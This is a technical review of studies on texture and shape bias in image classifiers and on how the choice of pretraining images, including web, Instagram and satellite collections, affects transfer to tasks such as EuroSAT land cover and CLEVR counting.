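In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the source of the preference for texture in the training procedure. They suspected random cropping, because a small crop often cuts off an object's outline but leaves its texture. The table shows their results for ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's labels.

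| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same, with larger crops, stronger augmentation and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network prefers shape without having seen any stylised images, though its ImageNet accuracy is 5.5 points lower.

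The training objective mattered less than augmentation. Hermann and colleagues froze encoders pretrained in different ways and trained new ImageNet classifiers on top. The shape bias was 21.9% for supervised pretraining, 32.3% for rotation prediction and 37.0% for SimCLR. But supervised pretraining with SimCLR's augmentations reached 40.4%, so most of SimCLR's advantage probably came from its augmentations. A label-free method that matches altered views of the same image, using mainly random crops, scored only 14.4%, so ImageNet's labels, with their 120 dog breeds, are probably not the only cause of texture bias.

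A network's features can also contain shape information that its classifier does not use. Hermann and colleagues fitted linear probes to the last feature maps of a frozen ResNet-50 to predict the shape and texture categories of the conflicting images. The probes identified 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures, where chance is 6.25%. The network's classifier had named the shape in only about 16% of cases. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on stylised images, but the gap is very large.

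In frozen transfer, a new classifier can give weight to shape even if the original classifier didn't. But some shape information is harder to recover from the single vector that linear probes normally use. Accuracy at classifying shape fell when the network averaged its feature maps into that vector, which is consistent with the gains from using features from earlier layers and keeping rough position information.

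### Problems with a forced choice

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that testing which of two conflicting cues a network follows doesn't measure how much it depends on each. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue when the two conflict but still depend on the other in ordinary photographs. The test also leaves out colour and can't be applied to subjects such as satellite images, where many classes have no separate shape and texture to recombine.

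They also object to how Geirhos and colleagues built the test:

- The texture pictures contain colour and pieces of shape. A "chair texture", for instance, consists of many chairs.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, which favours it in networks that pool evidence from the whole image.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

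Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that shape bias is only a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. In practice, convolutional networks choosing from their full set of classes named the shape in 4% of the conflicting images and the texture in 21%, on average, so the score leaves out most of their answers.

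Kim and colleagues made a replacement test with separate shape and texture pictures, using categories that people and networks recognise easily. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the original test to 0.49, which is almost no preference. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found a preference for shape when they tested networks more as psychologists test children. The strong texture preference evidently depends on the test's design.

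### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy drops. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and four alterations:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To suppress local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
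- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the image to grey.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, so a low number means heavy reliance on the suppressed cue.

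| Observer | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
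| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Suppressing local shape hurts performance the most, both for people and for every model tested. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this reliance may have appeared as a texture bias in the cue-conflict test. Training matters as well as architecture, since the modern recipe more than doubles ResNet-50's local-shape score. The ordinary vision transformer scores about the same as the ResNet-50 trained with that recipe, and CLIP comes closest to people. EfficientNet scores only 24.0%, even though its pretraining used a 300-million-image dataset.

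The improvement from modern training may come partly from training on images similar to the test images. The recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another, and random erasing, which blanks out patches. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such augmentations resemble their shuffling. Their results support this concern, because the four convolutional networks trained with CutMix all kept more accuracy under local shuffling than the four trained without it.

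Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only these grid lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the lines alone and 6.9% with full shuffling. The lines account for roughly half of the drop, so the basic network probably relies less on local shape than its shuffling scores suggest, although the lines also interrupt some real contours.

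### Matching the strength of the alterations

A larger drop for shape than for texture could also mean that the shuffling removed more of the shape signal than the filter removed of the texture signal. Burgert and colleagues found that a bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while 6-by-6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape signal.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the damage. They described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features, projected these into a space that separates the 16 categories, and computed

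$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}.$$

A Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) of 0 means the alteration left the categories as separable as before. Jiang and colleagues then compared Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, with smooth warping, which suppresses shape without adding cuts. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. This is the opposite of the order Burgert and colleagues found, and it suggests texture matters more than shape.

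The new result isn't decisive either. Jiang and colleagues matched the strength of the two alterations, but they also changed the alterations themselves, and Gaussian blur damages edges more than a bilateral filter does. Their index, the SDI, also fits the category space to only 800 images using up to 512 dimensions, so some of the separation between categories is probably accidental. An alteration could raise the SDI by destroying this accidental separation, without removing anything useful for recognition.

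Whether ImageNet networks rely more on local shape or on texture is therefore still unsettled, but both studies found that colour matters least for these photographs. Comparing networks under the same alteration is safer than comparing different alterations, because every network receives identical images.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also applied their method to ResNet-50s trained for different fields. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that chance became 0 and accuracy on unaltered images became 1:

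$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

On five sets of everyday photographs, suppressing shape hurt performance most, while suppressing texture or colour had little effect. Medical networks generally relied more on colour. On five sets of overhead images, suppressing texture hurt performance much more than on photographs, and suppressing shape hurt it less. Suppressing colour also caused a clear loss. Burgert and colleagues suggest these differences arise because texture-like patterns define many overhead classes, such as fields and residential areas.

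An earlier experiment supports the idea that how much a network relies on a visual cue depends on which classes it must tell apart. In *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) trained some networks to distinguish pigs from cats, dogs and lions, and others to distinguish pigs from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions. Smoothing away the pigs' texture hurt performance more in the second group, where only the pigs had visible hair.

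The main results for photographs came from networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, while the overhead networks were trained from scratch, which complicates the comparison between fields. Burgert and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned ImageNet networks on the overhead images. The overall pattern stayed much the same, but these networks lost up to 7% more performance when shape was suppressed, and up to 20% less when texture or colour was suppressed, than networks trained from scratch. ImageNet pretraining thus seems to make networks rely more on shape even after fine-tuning, in a field where they otherwise learn to use texture and colour. The mismatch with satellite images could be larger for a frozen encoder.

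These experiments measure how much a network relies on a cue, not how well its features transfer. A network that loses less accuracy when a filter removes texture may just be more robust, and may classify the unaltered images as well or better. The encoder may also retain texture information that the original classifier used little but a new linear probe could use. Frozen ImageNet encoders often exceed 90% accuracy on EuroSAT, so they must retain much of the information the task needs. EuroSAT wasn't among the five overhead datasets, which have much finer resolution. Crop rows that a filter would smooth out in a sharp aerial photograph aren't visible at EuroSAT's 10 metres per pixel.

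Studies disagree about which cues ImageNet networks use in photographs, which makes transfer even harder to predict. If the networks rely mainly on texture, as Geirhos and colleagues found, their features should suit land cover classification fairly well, but less so if they rely on local shape. Neither account helps much in predicting transfer to counting objects in CLEVR, where the correct count is the same for three cubes as for three spheres, whatever their surfaces look like.

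A network's preferred visual cue poorly predicts how well it generalises, even on ImageNet's own classes. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to do worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Among networks not trained to resist adversarial attacks, a stronger shape bias correlated moderately with better results, and only on sketches, artistic renditions and stylised images. A ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on about 100 million photographs had the same shape bias as the baseline (0.21) but generally performed better.

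None of these studies ran a direct test for satellite images. Such a test would fit linear probes on EuroSAT to encoders that have the same architecture and training photographs but different cue preferences, such as the ResNet-50s of Hermann and colleagues.

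## Experiments that change the pretraining images

To test whether ImageNet's photographs cause part of the transfer gap, researchers pretrain the same network on other photographs, ideally the same number of them. The test only makes sense if large photograph collections differ in ways a network can detect, which isn't obvious because most of them come from the web.

### Telling collections apart

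In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name the dataset that an image came from, and it did so with high accuracy. The datasets of that time were small. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with six much larger collections:

- YFCC, 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr
- CC, 12 million captioned images from across the web
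- DataComp, a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages
- LAION, two billion captioned images, also from Common Crawl
- WIT, 11.5 million images from Wikipedia
- ImageNet, in its full version of 14 million images

In the main test, they trained a ConvNeXt network about the size of ResNet-50 on a million images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Across all 20 ways of choosing three of the six collections, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. The hardest combination included both DataComp and LAION, whose makers used CLIP to filter the same web archive. With all six collections, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Even a network with 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% on the main test.

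A network could identify an image's collection from something trivial, such as how each collection compresses its files. Liu and He therefore degraded all the training and test images. Accuracy was still 78.1% with heavy blurring and 75.1% with strong noise, but fell to 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They also ruled out memorisation by splitting YFCC at random into three fake datasets. Networks could memorise which fake dataset each training image belonged to, but did no better than chance on new images.

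Twenty machine-learning researchers took the same test and averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples without a time limit. They mentioned white backgrounds and product pictures as signs of DataComp, and people and scenery as signs of YFCC. Liu and He couldn't establish which cues the networks used. The cues probably include some of the images' content, because an encoder trained only to identify which of the six collections an image came from reached 34.8% on ImageNet under a linear probe. The same encoder with random weights scored 6.7%.

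A network can distinguish two image collections that differ only very slightly. ImageNetV2 is a later test set whose makers tried to follow ImageNet's original collection procedure exactly. A network trained on only 8,000 images from each set distinguished ImageNetV2 images from ImageNet validation images with 81.8% accuracy.

### Does a signature matter for transfer?

Liu and He found that a linear probe on a masked autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet without labels could tell whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp with 76.2% accuracy. The encoder therefore represents differences between the collections, but a network that can recognise a collection doesn't necessarily transfer badly from it, because a probe for another task could ignore those differences.

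In a second, more informative experiment, Liu and He pretrained one network on each of the six collections with MoCo v3, a successor to MoCo-v2, and measured each network's loss on held-out images from all six. They also trained a network on an equal mix of the six collections, using the same total number of images.

| Held-out images | Pretrained on the same collection | Best of the other five | Pretrained on the mixture |
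|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.761 | 1.941 (ImageNet) | 1.940 |
| CC | 1.759 | 1.891 (DataComp) | 1.841 |
| DataComp | 1.772 | 1.787 (LAION) | 1.822 |
| WIT | 1.742 | 2.012 (CC) | 1.915 |
| LAION | 1.779 | 1.801 (DataComp) | 1.847 |
| ImageNet | 1.742 | 1.970 (CC) | 1.860 |

Loss on each collection was lowest for the network pretrained on it. The network pretrained on the mixture had the lowest average loss across the six collections (1.871, against 1.912 for CC, the best single collection). It came second on four collections and third on DataComp and LAION, which are so similar that the network pretrained on either one beat it on the other. So a mixture is a good choice when the target is unknown, but a poor one if a closely matching collection exists.

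The size of the effect depends on the objective. When Liu and He repeated the experiment with masked autoencoders, the model pretrained on each collection again had the lowest loss on that collection, but the differences were much smaller. On ImageNet, the losses ranged only from 0.389 to 0.397. Neither experiment measures accuracy on a downstream task, and a lower matching loss may not lead to better results on land cover or counting tasks.

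### Equal-sized collections on 20 tasks

Kotar and colleagues did measure downstream performance. They drew 1.3 million images each from ImageNet, Places, Kinetics (video clips of human actions) and Taskonomy (photographs of building interiors), sampling evenly across Places categories, Kinetics videos and Taskonomy buildings. A fifth set, the mixture, took a quarter of its images from each of the four. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on every set with MoCo-v2 and with SwAV, for 200 passes each, giving ten directly comparable encoders. Another 20 encoders varied the amount of training, the size of the ImageNet subset or the method.

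Kotar and colleagues froze all 30 encoders and tested them on 20 tasks, which they sorted by output (one answer per image or one per pixel) and by subject. "Semantic" tasks involve identifying what something is, and "structural" tasks involve layout, number or movement. EuroSAT is a semantic task and CLEVR counting is a structural one. They used a linear probe for both. The tasks with one answer per pixel used larger decoders that also read some of the encoder's earlier layers, so those results are weaker evidence about the final representation.

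To test whether similar images help, they paired each pretraining set with one task:

| Pretraining set | Matched task |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | recognising objects in Caltech-101 |
| Places | recognising scenes in SUN397 |
| Kinetics | predicting the action in Kinetics frames |
| Taskonomy | estimating depth in Taskonomy images |

On all four tasks, the best of the ten encoders was one of the two pretrained on the matched set. If the pretraining images made no difference, this would happen with probability $(2/10)^4$, or 0.16%, so the result is strong evidence that they matter, even with only four tasks. For Kinetics and Taskonomy, the downstream images came from the pretraining dataset itself, which is a closer match than most users could arrange. The ranking of the encoders also depended on the pretraining objective.

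The mixture wasn't the best pretraining set for any of the four tasks, although a quarter of its images came from the matched set. Kotar and colleagues conclude that simply combining datasets might not be a good strategy. Liu and He's mixture also didn't have the lowest loss outright on any target, but they recommend mixing because they look at the average over all the targets.

### What the 20 tasks imply for EuroSAT and CLEVR

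None of the pretraining sets consists of satellite images or rendered shapes, so neither EuroSAT nor CLEVR counting had an encoder pretrained on similar images. Kotar and colleagues published the scores for individual tasks only as charts, so the exact gap between ImageNet and Places pretraining on either task is unavailable. The best self-supervised encoder beat a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels on 17 of the 20 tasks, including EuroSAT and CLEVR counting. The exceptions were ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of pet photographs. But this compares one supervised encoder with the best of 30 self-supervised ones, chosen on the test results, which would favour self-supervision even if the methods were equally good.

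Most of the winning encoders were pretrained on ImageNet or Places. Kotar and colleagues suggest that self-supervised pretraining benefits from well-organised collections. Another possible explanation is that 1.3 million video frames or room photographs are less varied than 1.3 million separate web images, since frames from the same video look alike. Kotar and colleagues also chose the settings for every task using a SwAV encoder pretrained on ImageNet, which may have given ImageNet a small advantage.

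Equal class sizes don't seem to matter. Kotar and colleagues built two unbalanced subsets of ImageNet. The number of images per class rose steadily in one and exponentially, from 1 to 1,000, in the other. Compared with a balanced subset of the same size, the first made no significant difference and the second was slightly better, by an average of 1.53% ($p$ = 0.01). Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues, in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, likewise report that MoCo works well on both balanced and unbalanced datasets, and on photographs of both scenes and objects.

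ImageNet accuracy was only weakly linked to performance on structural tasks, and the correlation was most negative for structural tasks with one answer per image, a group that includes CLEVR counting. Those tasks use much the same linear layer and loss as ImageNet classification, so Kotar and colleagues rule out the read-out as the cause. They suggest that encoders that do very well on ImageNet may be overfitting to one type of task.

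However, the pretraining images could also produce this pattern. Two of the four tasks in this group use views from a simulated house, and an encoder pretrained on building interiors could do well on those tasks and badly on ImageNet simply because of that training. Some of the negative correlation may reflect similarity between the pretraining and task images rather than a conflict between recognising objects and understanding layout. This explanation is less convincing for CLEVR, because no pretraining set resembles it.

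Differences between training runs are too small to explain these results. Three SwAV encoders that differed only in their random starting weights had scores that varied, on average, by less than 0.85% of their mean.

### Collecting images without labels

ImageNet's makers searched the web for images of 1,000 chosen classes, which may have narrowed the range of images they collected. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, tried to avoid this problem with a dataset of about the same size that has no classes. Their main purpose was ethical, as they wanted pretraining images with clear licences and no people. They began with the 100 million Flickr images in YFCC, kept those with a permissive licence, and removed any in which a detector found a face or a body. They allowed each photographer at most 80 images, so that a few prolific users wouldn't dominate, and paid annotators to check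 the remaining images by hand.

Asano and colleagues ran existing classifiers on PASS and found that the predicted objects and places were more varied than for ImageNet. Comparing the two datasets is therefore close to a test of variety at a fixed size, although PASS also has no people. They tested that difference separately by removing people from ImageNet, which had almost no effect on downstream results.

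With frozen encoders, pretraining on PASS beat pretraining on ImageNet, ImageNet without people and Places205 on 8 of 13 tests. After fine-tuning for object detection and segmentation on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, PASS came within a point of ImageNet. Asano and colleagues used training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for ImageNet, so PASS might do somewhat better with settings tuned for it. Encoders still did better when they were pretrained on the same dataset they were tested on.

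These results suggest that ImageNet's class-based selection of images adds little to self-supervised pretraining, and that a more varied collection of the same size helps modestly at best. The 13 tests cover objects, scenes, flowers and dried plant specimens, but nothing resembling satellite images or rendered scenes.

### A billion Instagram photographs

The collections above are all small by recent standards. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) used the SwAV objective to pretrain SEER, a family of convolutional networks with 42 million to 10 billion parameters, on a billion public Instagram images. They picked the images at random, without filtering, and a sample of them came from 192 countries.

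At 693 million parameters, the SEER network beat a SwAV network pretrained on ImageNet on 17 of 25 linear-probe tasks. If each task were a coin toss, 17 or more wins would come up about 5% of the time, so the count alone is only moderate evidence that the Instagram images were better. Several tasks also share images, so they amount to fewer than 25 independent tests.

The table compares the two networks, with frozen weights, on individual tasks, which are more revealing. The last two rows come from dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes on a black background. For these, the probe has to sort the shape's position or angle into one of 16 bins.

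| Linear-probe task | SwAV on ImageNet | SwAV on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Pets | 89.1% | 79.7% |
| Places205 | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| dSprites, position | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| dSprites, angle | 75.2% | 75.9% |

SEER, the Instagram network, does worse on ImageNet and much worse on pets, many of whose breeds are also ImageNet classes. It does slightly better on scenes. On the dSprites shapes, the closest of these tasks to CLEVR, training on nearly 800 times as many images made no real difference. Goyal and colleagues had included dSprites to test whether better handling of position and angle could explain why SEER copes well with unusual photographs. They concluded that it couldn't and credited the variety of its training images instead.

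The gains on unusual photographs were large. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet, then tested them on other image sets with the same labels. They included a third SwAV network of the same size, pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet.

| Test images | ImageNet-1k | Larger ImageNet | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.9% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| Artistic renditions | 42.8% | 47.8% | 51.0% |
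| Sketches | 32.0% | 37.9% | 40.2% |
| ObjectNet | 44.7% | 50.0% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 28.0% | 37.8% | 43.6% |

ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are sets of photographs that are difficult for ImageNet networks. On all four unusual test sets, increasing the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to about 14 million produced more than half of the total gain, and a further seventyfold increase produced the rest, so adding images helped with diminishing returns. But these networks were fine-tuned, and the labels stayed the same throughout. In earlier experiments on loss functions, changing the look of the images did less harm than changing the labels, so robustness to sketches is weak evidence about performance on counting.

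When Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned their 10-billion-parameter network on 1% of ImageNet's labels, it scored 62.4%. A SimCLR v2 network less than a tenth as large, pretrained on ImageNet's images without labels, scored 74.9%. With 10% of the labels, the scores were 78.8% and 80.1%. The methods also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that unlabelled images like those in the target task help most when labels are scarce, and that a much larger general collection doesn't fully replace them.

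Variety also helps most where ImageNet's coverage is poor. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from 54 countries, SEER beat a supervised ImageNet network of the same size by 11.8 points for African households (66.0% against 54.2%) and 8.4 points for European ones (84.6% against 76.2%). Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the wider geographic spread of the Instagram images. The two networks also had different training objectives, which could explain some of SEER's overall lead but less easily explains why the lead was larger for African households.

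### SEER on land cover and counting

Goyal and colleagues say that SEER consistently outperforms ImageNet models on satellite and structured images, but on EuroSAT the margin can only be small. The smallest SEER network, trained on about one billion images, scored 96.6%. Two vision transformers had the same score, one trained on the labels of ImageNet-1k (about 1.3 million images) and the other on the larger ImageNet (about 14 million). All three were tested with a linear probe trained on 10,000 labelled satellite images. Their architectures differ, so the comparison could still hide a small effect of the pretraining data.

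The same small SEER network did best on CLEVR counting, but its Instagram training images may not be the reason. It counted correctly in 86.1% of the scenes, while the two transformers did so in 53.4% and 54.8%. No frozen encoder in the earlier comparisons came close to 86%. But the transformers also located the dSprites shapes only about 24% of the time, while a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels reached 95.1%. The architecture, or the way Goyal and colleagues read out its features, evidently had a huge effect on spatial tasks in this study, and that effect alone could explain the counting result.

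Results on CLEVR distance support this explanation. A large convolutional BYOL encoder in the same study, pretrained only on ImageNet, scored 68.4% on the task, 13 points above the frozen supervised ResNet-50 in VTAB. An ImageNet encoder can therefore also do unusually well on rendered scenes under this procedure. Attributing SEER's results to its pretraining images would require comparing it with the SwAV network of the same architecture, and those two performed equally well on dSprites.

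### Number, variety, similarity and compute

These studies differ in the number of distinct images, how varied the images are, how closely they resemble the target, and how long training lasts. "More diverse data" can refer to any of these differences.

Similarity to the target images has the most consistent support. The matched set came first in all four of Kotar and colleagues' pairs and all six of Liu and He's, and matched images also outperformed PASS. With the number of images fixed, more variety improves the average over many targets but leaves fewer images that suit any particular one. Kotar and colleagues' mixture, for example, contained only about 325,000 matched images instead of 1.3 million.

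A larger collection can avoid this trade-off. If only 0.13% of a billion photographs are relevant to a task, that is still 1.3 million images, as many as in one of the complete matched sets. This is probably the main reason why SEER, which used a vastly larger collection, did well on so many tasks, while Kotar and colleagues' mixture, which added variety at a fixed size, disappointed.

The relevant images must still influence the encoder, but in this example they make up about one in 800 of the images seen in training. Goyal and colleagues warn that a network with too little capacity may learn only the most common subjects in such a collection, and they made their networks larger partly for this reason. Increasing the network from 693 million to 10 billion parameters, with the same images, raised ImageNet linear-probe accuracy from 76.0% to 79.8% and ObjectNet accuracy after fine-tuning from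 54.3% to 60.2%. When a very large web-trained encoder outperforms an ordinary ImageNet one, part of the gain may therefore come from the model's size rather than its training images.

The difference in compute is easier to overlook. SEER made one pass through its billion images, equal in training steps to about 780 passes through ImageNet-1k at the same batch size. Kotar and colleagues trained each network for 200 passes over 1.3 million images, processing 260 million images in total. SEER therefore used roughly 770 times as many different images but processed only about four times as many in total. Matching compute as well would require training the ImageNet network for about 780 passes, by which point repeated images may be less useful than new ones.

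The argument about relevant images leads to different predictions for EuroSAT and CLEVR. A web-scale collection probably contains some aerial and satellite views, so it could help with land cover, though a satellite-only collection would contain far more. The web-trained DINOv2 and DINOv3 gained little on EuroSAT when all its labels were available, so any benefit of varied images should be easier to see with few labels or on harder satellite datasets.

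More photographs are less likely to help with counting. The obstacle is probably the objective of matching random crops, which more pictures don't change, rather than a shortage of suitable images. The web already has plenty of pictures of several objects. This explanation fits the near tie on CLEVR between an encoder distilled from DINOv2 and one trained only on ImageNet, and it also fits SEER's result on dSprites. Pretraining on rendered scenes would supply more relevant images, but if the objective is the obstacle, they would help less than a training task that depends on number or distance.

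## Satellite images: generic and satellite-pretrained encoders compared

The previous experiments used no collection of satellite images, so they couldn't test in-domain pretraining, the most direct remedy for satellite tasks. If ImageNet's photographs cause the gap on EuroSAT, an encoder pretrained on satellite images with the same objective should clearly beat its ImageNet counterpart.

### Early comparisons

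An early test of this idea appeared in *In-domain representation learning for remote sensing* (2019). In a shorter follow-up, *Training general representations for remote sensing using in-domain knowledge* (2020), Neumann, Pinto and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on one labelled collection of overhead images and then fine-tuned it on another. They used EuroSAT, RESISC45, the aerial photographs of UC Merced, and two much larger sets from the Sentinel satellites, BigEarthNet and So2Sat. The last row of the table uses whichever other collection worked best for pretraining, which slightly inflates its results.

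| Pretraining before fine-tuning | EuroSAT, 100 labels | EuroSAT, 1,000 labels | EuroSAT, all labels | UC Merced, 100 labels | UC Merced, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 91.7% | 98.5% | 50.8% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet | 87.3% | 96.8% | 99.1% | 79.9% | 99.0% |
| Overhead images | 91.3% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 91.0% | 99.6% |

With 100 labels, overhead pretraining beat ImageNet by 4.0 points on EuroSAT and 11.1 on UC Merced. With 1,000 labels, it led by less than a point on both. Neumann and colleagues trained each overhead network from both random and ImageNet weights and kept the better version. The ImageNet start gave better results on all five collections, so the overhead networks were probably ImageNet networks with extra training. The experiment therefore tests adding satellite images to ImageNet pretraining rather than replacing it.

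A pretraining dataset's similarity to the target was a poor guide to how much it would help. BigEarthNet has 590,000 images from the same satellite as EuroSAT, but pretraining on it gave 96.45% accuracy with 1,000 EuroSAT labels, slightly below ImageNet's 96.84%. RESISC45, which has only 31,500 images, taken from Google Earth, gave 97.14%. Neumann and colleagues suspect that RESISC45 benefits from its mixture of resolutions and more reliable labels.

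### Five matched pairs

Public satellite encoders usually differ from generic ones in objective, architecture and size as well as in their pretraining images. Agrawal and colleagues reduced these differences by pairing each of five satellite encoders with a generic encoder that has the same objective and architecture.

| Satellite encoder | Its pretraining images | Generic partner |
|---|---|---|
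| SatDINO | fMoW | DINO, pretrained on ImageNet |
| Satellite DINOv3 | 493 million satellite images from the company Maxar | DINOv3, pretrained on 1.7 billion web images |
| SatMAE | fMoW | masked autoencoder, pretrained on ImageNet |
| Scale-MAE | fMoW | the same masked autoencoder |
| RemoteCLIP | captioned overhead images, added after CLIP's own training | CLIP |

fMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains about 413,000 sharp satellite images, sorted by what people use each site for. Five more encoders, including a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's labels, bring the total to 14.

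Agrawal and colleagues froze all 14 encoders and tested them on five sets of overhead scenes (EuroSAT, RESISC45, UC Merced, PatternNet and RSICD). They trained each probe on 10% of a dataset's images and tested it on the other 90%, using six random splits. The table shows how many percentage points each satellite encoder scored above its partner under a linear probe. An asterisk marks a significant difference in at least five of the six splits, based on a test comparing the two encoders image by image. The table omits the two datasets that RemoteCLIP had seen during pretraining.

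| Satellite encoder | PatternNet | RSICD | EuroSAT | UC Merced | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatDINO | +0.3* | +1.9* | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7* |
| Scale-MAE | +0.1 | +4.7* | +0.8* | −2.2 | +1.9* |
| RemoteCLIP | +0.4* | – | +1.5* | – | +1.7* |
| SatMAE | −2.0* | −2.6* | −1.2* | −8.8* | −6.5* |
| Satellite DINOv3 | −1.9* | −13.3* | −1.6* | −22.5* | −12.4* |

Three of the satellite encoders mostly beat their generic counterparts, and two lost on every dataset. The losses were much larger than the gains. Both were larger under k-NN, ranging from a gain of 20.7 points for Scale-MAE on RSICD to a loss of 41.8 points for the satellite DINOv3 on UC Merced.

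The most informative contrast is between SatMAE and Scale-MAE, two masked autoencoders of the same size pretrained on the same fMoW images. Scale-MAE beat the ImageNet version on four datasets, while SatMAE lost to it on all five. On RESISC45, Scale-MAE scored 86.2% and SatMAE scored 77.8%. Since the pretraining images were the same, the difference must come from the training recipe. Scale-MAE accounts for how much ground each pixel covers and reconstructs coarse and fine detail separately.

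*SatDINO* (Straka and Gruber, 2025) provides the best evidence that pretraining on satellite images helps, since its model beat DINO on every dataset with fewer than a third as many pretraining images. But it also changed the training method, spreading the sizes of the small crops evenly over a range and training the network to estimate each image's ground resolution. Removing DINO's usual image alterations, including colour jitter and blur, lowered k-NN accuracy on fMoW from 68.9% to 63.4%. This result doesn't support the worry that colour jitter would damage satellite features, although colour matters less for distinguishing fMoW's classes than for distinguishing agricultural crops.

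The other pairs aren't perfectly matched either. DINOv3's web collection is more than three times as large as its satellite one, and RemoteCLIP starts from the same CLIP weights it is compared with, so its gains show the value of adding satellite training to web training. With only one public checkpoint per model, the study can't separate the effect of the images from that of the training recipe. It may also understate the performance of SatDINO and Scale-MAE, which ran without information about ground resolution. Agrawal and colleagues work at SatSure Analytics, a satellite-analytics company that supplied the computing. This could be a conflict of interest, but the results don't favour satellite models as a group, and anyone can download the encoders and repeat the tests.

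### How much of the EuroSAT gap needs satellite images

On EuroSAT, no satellite-pretrained encoder beat the generic encoder it was paired with by more than 1.5 points under a linear probe. The next table gives the scores, from probes trained on about 1,600 labelled images.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | k-NN | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on labels | ImageNet | 86.9% | 90.9% |
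| Masked autoencoder | ImageNet | 83.5% | 94.9% |
| DINO | ImageNet | 90.7% | 96.2% |
| DINOv3 | web | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| SatMAE | satellite | 83.7% | 93.7% |
| Satellite DINOv3 | satellite | 86.6% | 94.3% |
| Scale-MAE | satellite | 87.2% | 95.7% |
| SatDINO | satellite | 92.2% | 96.4% |

SatDINO scored highest, 5.5 points above the supervised ResNet-18. DINO, which was pretrained on ImageNet like the ResNet-18, scored 5.3 points above it, so almost all of the improvement is possible without pretraining on satellite images. DINO's network is about eight times as large as the ResNet-18 and has a different architecture, so the training objective may not explain the whole gain. Size can't be essential to a high score, though, since ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's labels with a projector reached 97.5% in an earlier experiment that used more EuroSAT labels.

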